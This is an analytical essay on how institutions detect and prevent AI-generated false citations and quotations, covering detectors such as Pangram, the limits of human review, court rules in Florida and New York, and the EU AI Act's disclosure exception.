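AI-text detectors are useful to a publication that bans AI writing, but Badalova and Mayr point out that detectors such as Pangram do not look up references. A detector can correctly label a report as human-written and still miss the five invented studies its author copied from a chatbot. It can also flag an accurate column because AI wrote it.

The test by Desai and colleagues showed that the best detectors now rarely mistake human writing for AI, at least in English. NeurIPS (2026) cites audits that put Pangram's false-positive rate below 0.1%. NeurIPS also ran Pangram on 159 papers from a conference held in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and none scored as even half AI-written.

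The meaning of a score is less clear, because it depends on the length of the passages checked. NeurIPS required authors in one section of its 2026 conference to write their papers largely themselves. Pangram divides a paper into passages of 250 to 350 words and reports the percentage it classifies as AI-written. On that setting, 28% of the submissions scored 100%, but only 2% did with passages of about 100 words. Shorter passages show more precisely where the AI text is, but they also make Pangram more likely to miss it. NeurIPS used the 100-word passages and other evidence, such as authors' declarations about their AI use. It rejected 178 papers and asked for proof that another 123 had followed the policy.

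NeurIPS also had a language model complete passages a person had begun. Pangram never flagged a passage if AI had written 20% or less of it. The experiment used only ten passages, but it suggests why a detector would rarely catch the errors that matter most to newspapers. A false quotation of 25 words makes up about 8% of a 300-word passage. If the Ars Technica reporters wrote the rest of their article about Scott Shambaugh themselves, Pangram would probably not have flagged it.

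### What human reviewers miss

Almost every institution that published an AI error has promised more human review, but a long, careful review can still omit the check that would catch the error. The New York Times found invented or misattributed quotations in Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, published in May 2026. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, puts the number of doubtful quotations at 26. They had remained through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes.

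Rosenbaum had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine his language, and he disclosed this in the acknowledgments. His editors and proofreaders questioned citations and caught dead web links and false DOIs, but errors that "read cleanly" got through. Five days after publication, Times reporter Ben Mullin asked Rosenbaum for the source of a quotation attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the American military's research agency. Another quotation was attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher, who had never said it.

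Any of the editors could have asked Mullin's question about every quotation in the book. Thousands of tracked changes are good evidence that people read the prose closely, but an editor can improve a sentence many times without opening its source.

Rosenbaum also writes that AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. If he is right, an editor who checked every quotation in the first draft against its source could still have missed these changes, because they were made later. Editors have to check quotations after the last use of AI on the text.

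*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched 2.5 million papers for nonexistent references. The study traced 2,241 preprints, papers that researchers post online before publication, to the versions that journals later published after peer review. It estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references in the preprints remained in the published versions. The moderators of arXiv, a large preprint site, let through an estimated 78.8%.

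In these cases ordinary expert review failed, so an institution can't assume its experts will notice a fabricated citation while reviewing a paper for other problems. Moderators and peer reviewers mostly assess whether a paper is sound, and few look up every reference. The figures therefore don't measure how many errors a person would miss if checking references were their only task.

In some small experiments, people had to judge each citation. Verma asked three legal analysts whether 23 citations from court opinions and 23 from briefs supported the claims attached to them. On average, their answers matched the expected ones 88% of the time for the opinions and 84% for the briefs. Some of the expected answers may have been wrong, since a page that Verma chose as an incorrect citation could happen to support the claim. In the *GANDR* test, the two reviewers agreed with each other on 131 of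 the 148 claims.

People clearly did better than the *GANDR* tool at agreeing on a label, but their task was easier than an editor's because somebody had already picked out each claim for them to judge. An editor with a 2,000-word article has to decide which sentences to doubt, usually near a deadline and with some trust in the reporter who wrote them.

### Rules that require verification

Florida's new court rule makes anyone who signs a court filing responsible for the accuracy of its citations, whatever software was involved. Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), the signer represents that the legal authorities in the filing "exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on 15 June 2026 and also covers people without lawyers. A judge can respond to a breach with anything from a reprimand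 to dismissal of the case, after giving the signer a chance to explain.

The court also barred Florida's lower courts from imposing their own requirements to disclose AI use or certify accuracy, as several had done. The Seventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Artificial Intelligence Administrative Order*, for example, required anyone who used generative AI in a filing to disclose this on the document and certify that they had personally checked it. That order applied only to people who used AI, whereas the statewide rule also covers a lawyer who copies a fake case from a colleague's brief without knowing that a chatbot produced it.

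Its wording is also strict. Signers vouch for the general merits of a filing only to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief", but the new clause about authorities has no such limit. A signer who honestly believed a fake case was real would still seem to have broken the rule, although the judge could decide not to punish them. The wording is less clear about whether a real case is "accurately cited" if it doesn't support the argument, which is the sort of error that Verma's models had the most trouble with.

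New York's approach is similar, but its rule is aimed at AI users. Black (2026) explains in *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule* that lawyers and parties who plan to use AI must understand its capabilities and limits and ensure that their filings are accurate and contain no fictitious authorities.

Ars Technica's ban on using AI to extract or summarise material from named sources applies earlier in the process, removing the step in which a paraphrase had become a quotation. A reporter who copies words directly from the source may mistype them, but is unlikely to quote a sentence the source doesn't contain. However, an editor can't tell from a draft whether the reporter followed the rule. Asking for a link or recording with every quotation would let the editor check it.

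### The European disclosure rule and its exception

Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act. Under the article, organisations that use AI to generate or manipulate text published to inform the public "on matters of public interest" must disclose that the text is artificial. They don't have to if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Some law-enforcement uses are also exempt.

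The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to netzstrategen's *AI Content Disclosure*. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force six days earlier, postponed other parts of the Act, but Lumenova AI (2026) notes that it left this duty in place. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* also reports that the Omnibus affected only one of the duties in Article 50, not this one.

Whether the exception applies depends on what counts as review. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* describes draft guidelines that defined public interest broadly, to include health, consumer protection and cultural developments, and interpreted the exception narrowly. The European Commission (2026) issued the final guidelines on 20 July, with a section on the exception. netzstrategen, a digital agency, advises publishers to keep a record of the AI draft, a substantive review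 and a named person's approval. In its reading, the reviewer must have a real option to reject the text but doesn't have to find a mistake.

The exception is sensible in principle because, if publishers apply it honestly, the label will appear mostly on texts that nobody has reviewed, where readers most need a warning. But a publisher can qualify for it even if its review misses errors. CNET said that editors had fact-checked all its AI-assisted articles, but it later corrected more than half of them. A European publisher with the same process would probably not have had to label any of its articles.

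Readers also can't see a publisher's internal records. The AI articles on Elle's Belgian site carry a notice of editorial review that contradicts what their publisher told a broadcaster. A regulator could ask for the records behind such a notice, and that may be the more useful effect of the law. A newspaper that has to name an article's reviewer has a reason to give that person time to review it.

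### Missing evidence on whether the checks work

Tests measure how checkers perform on prepared lists of references, not whether a court receives fewer false citations or a newspaper prints fewer false quotations after adding a check. There seems to be no published before-and-after comparison for any of the newsrooms, courts or agencies that changed their procedures after an AI error.

Counting known cases won't show whether Florida's new rule prevents errors, because, as UNC Law Library points out, the public sees only the cases that someone caught and a court reported. If Florida's count falls next year, the cause could be the rule, better models or less noticeable errors. The count could even rise because the rule prompts judges to check for errors more often.

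A random sample of filings would be more informative. Florida's rule took effect statewide on 15 June 2026, so researchers could look up every citation in a few hundred briefs from before and after that date. They would need similar samples from a state that hadn't changed its rules to separate the rule's effect from that of better AI models.

Conferences could cheaply measure how well their own checks work. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of one large scan at about four cents a paper, so ICLR could rescan all 5,355 papers it accepted for roughly $214, plus the time people would spend confirming the flags. A second, independent checker would be best, because the first would probably miss the same references again.

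A newsroom could test its editors by adding a few false quotations to drafts, counting how many the editors catch and removing the rest before publication. Editors who know about the test may read more carefully than usual, so the result would probably overstate how many false quotations they normally catch.
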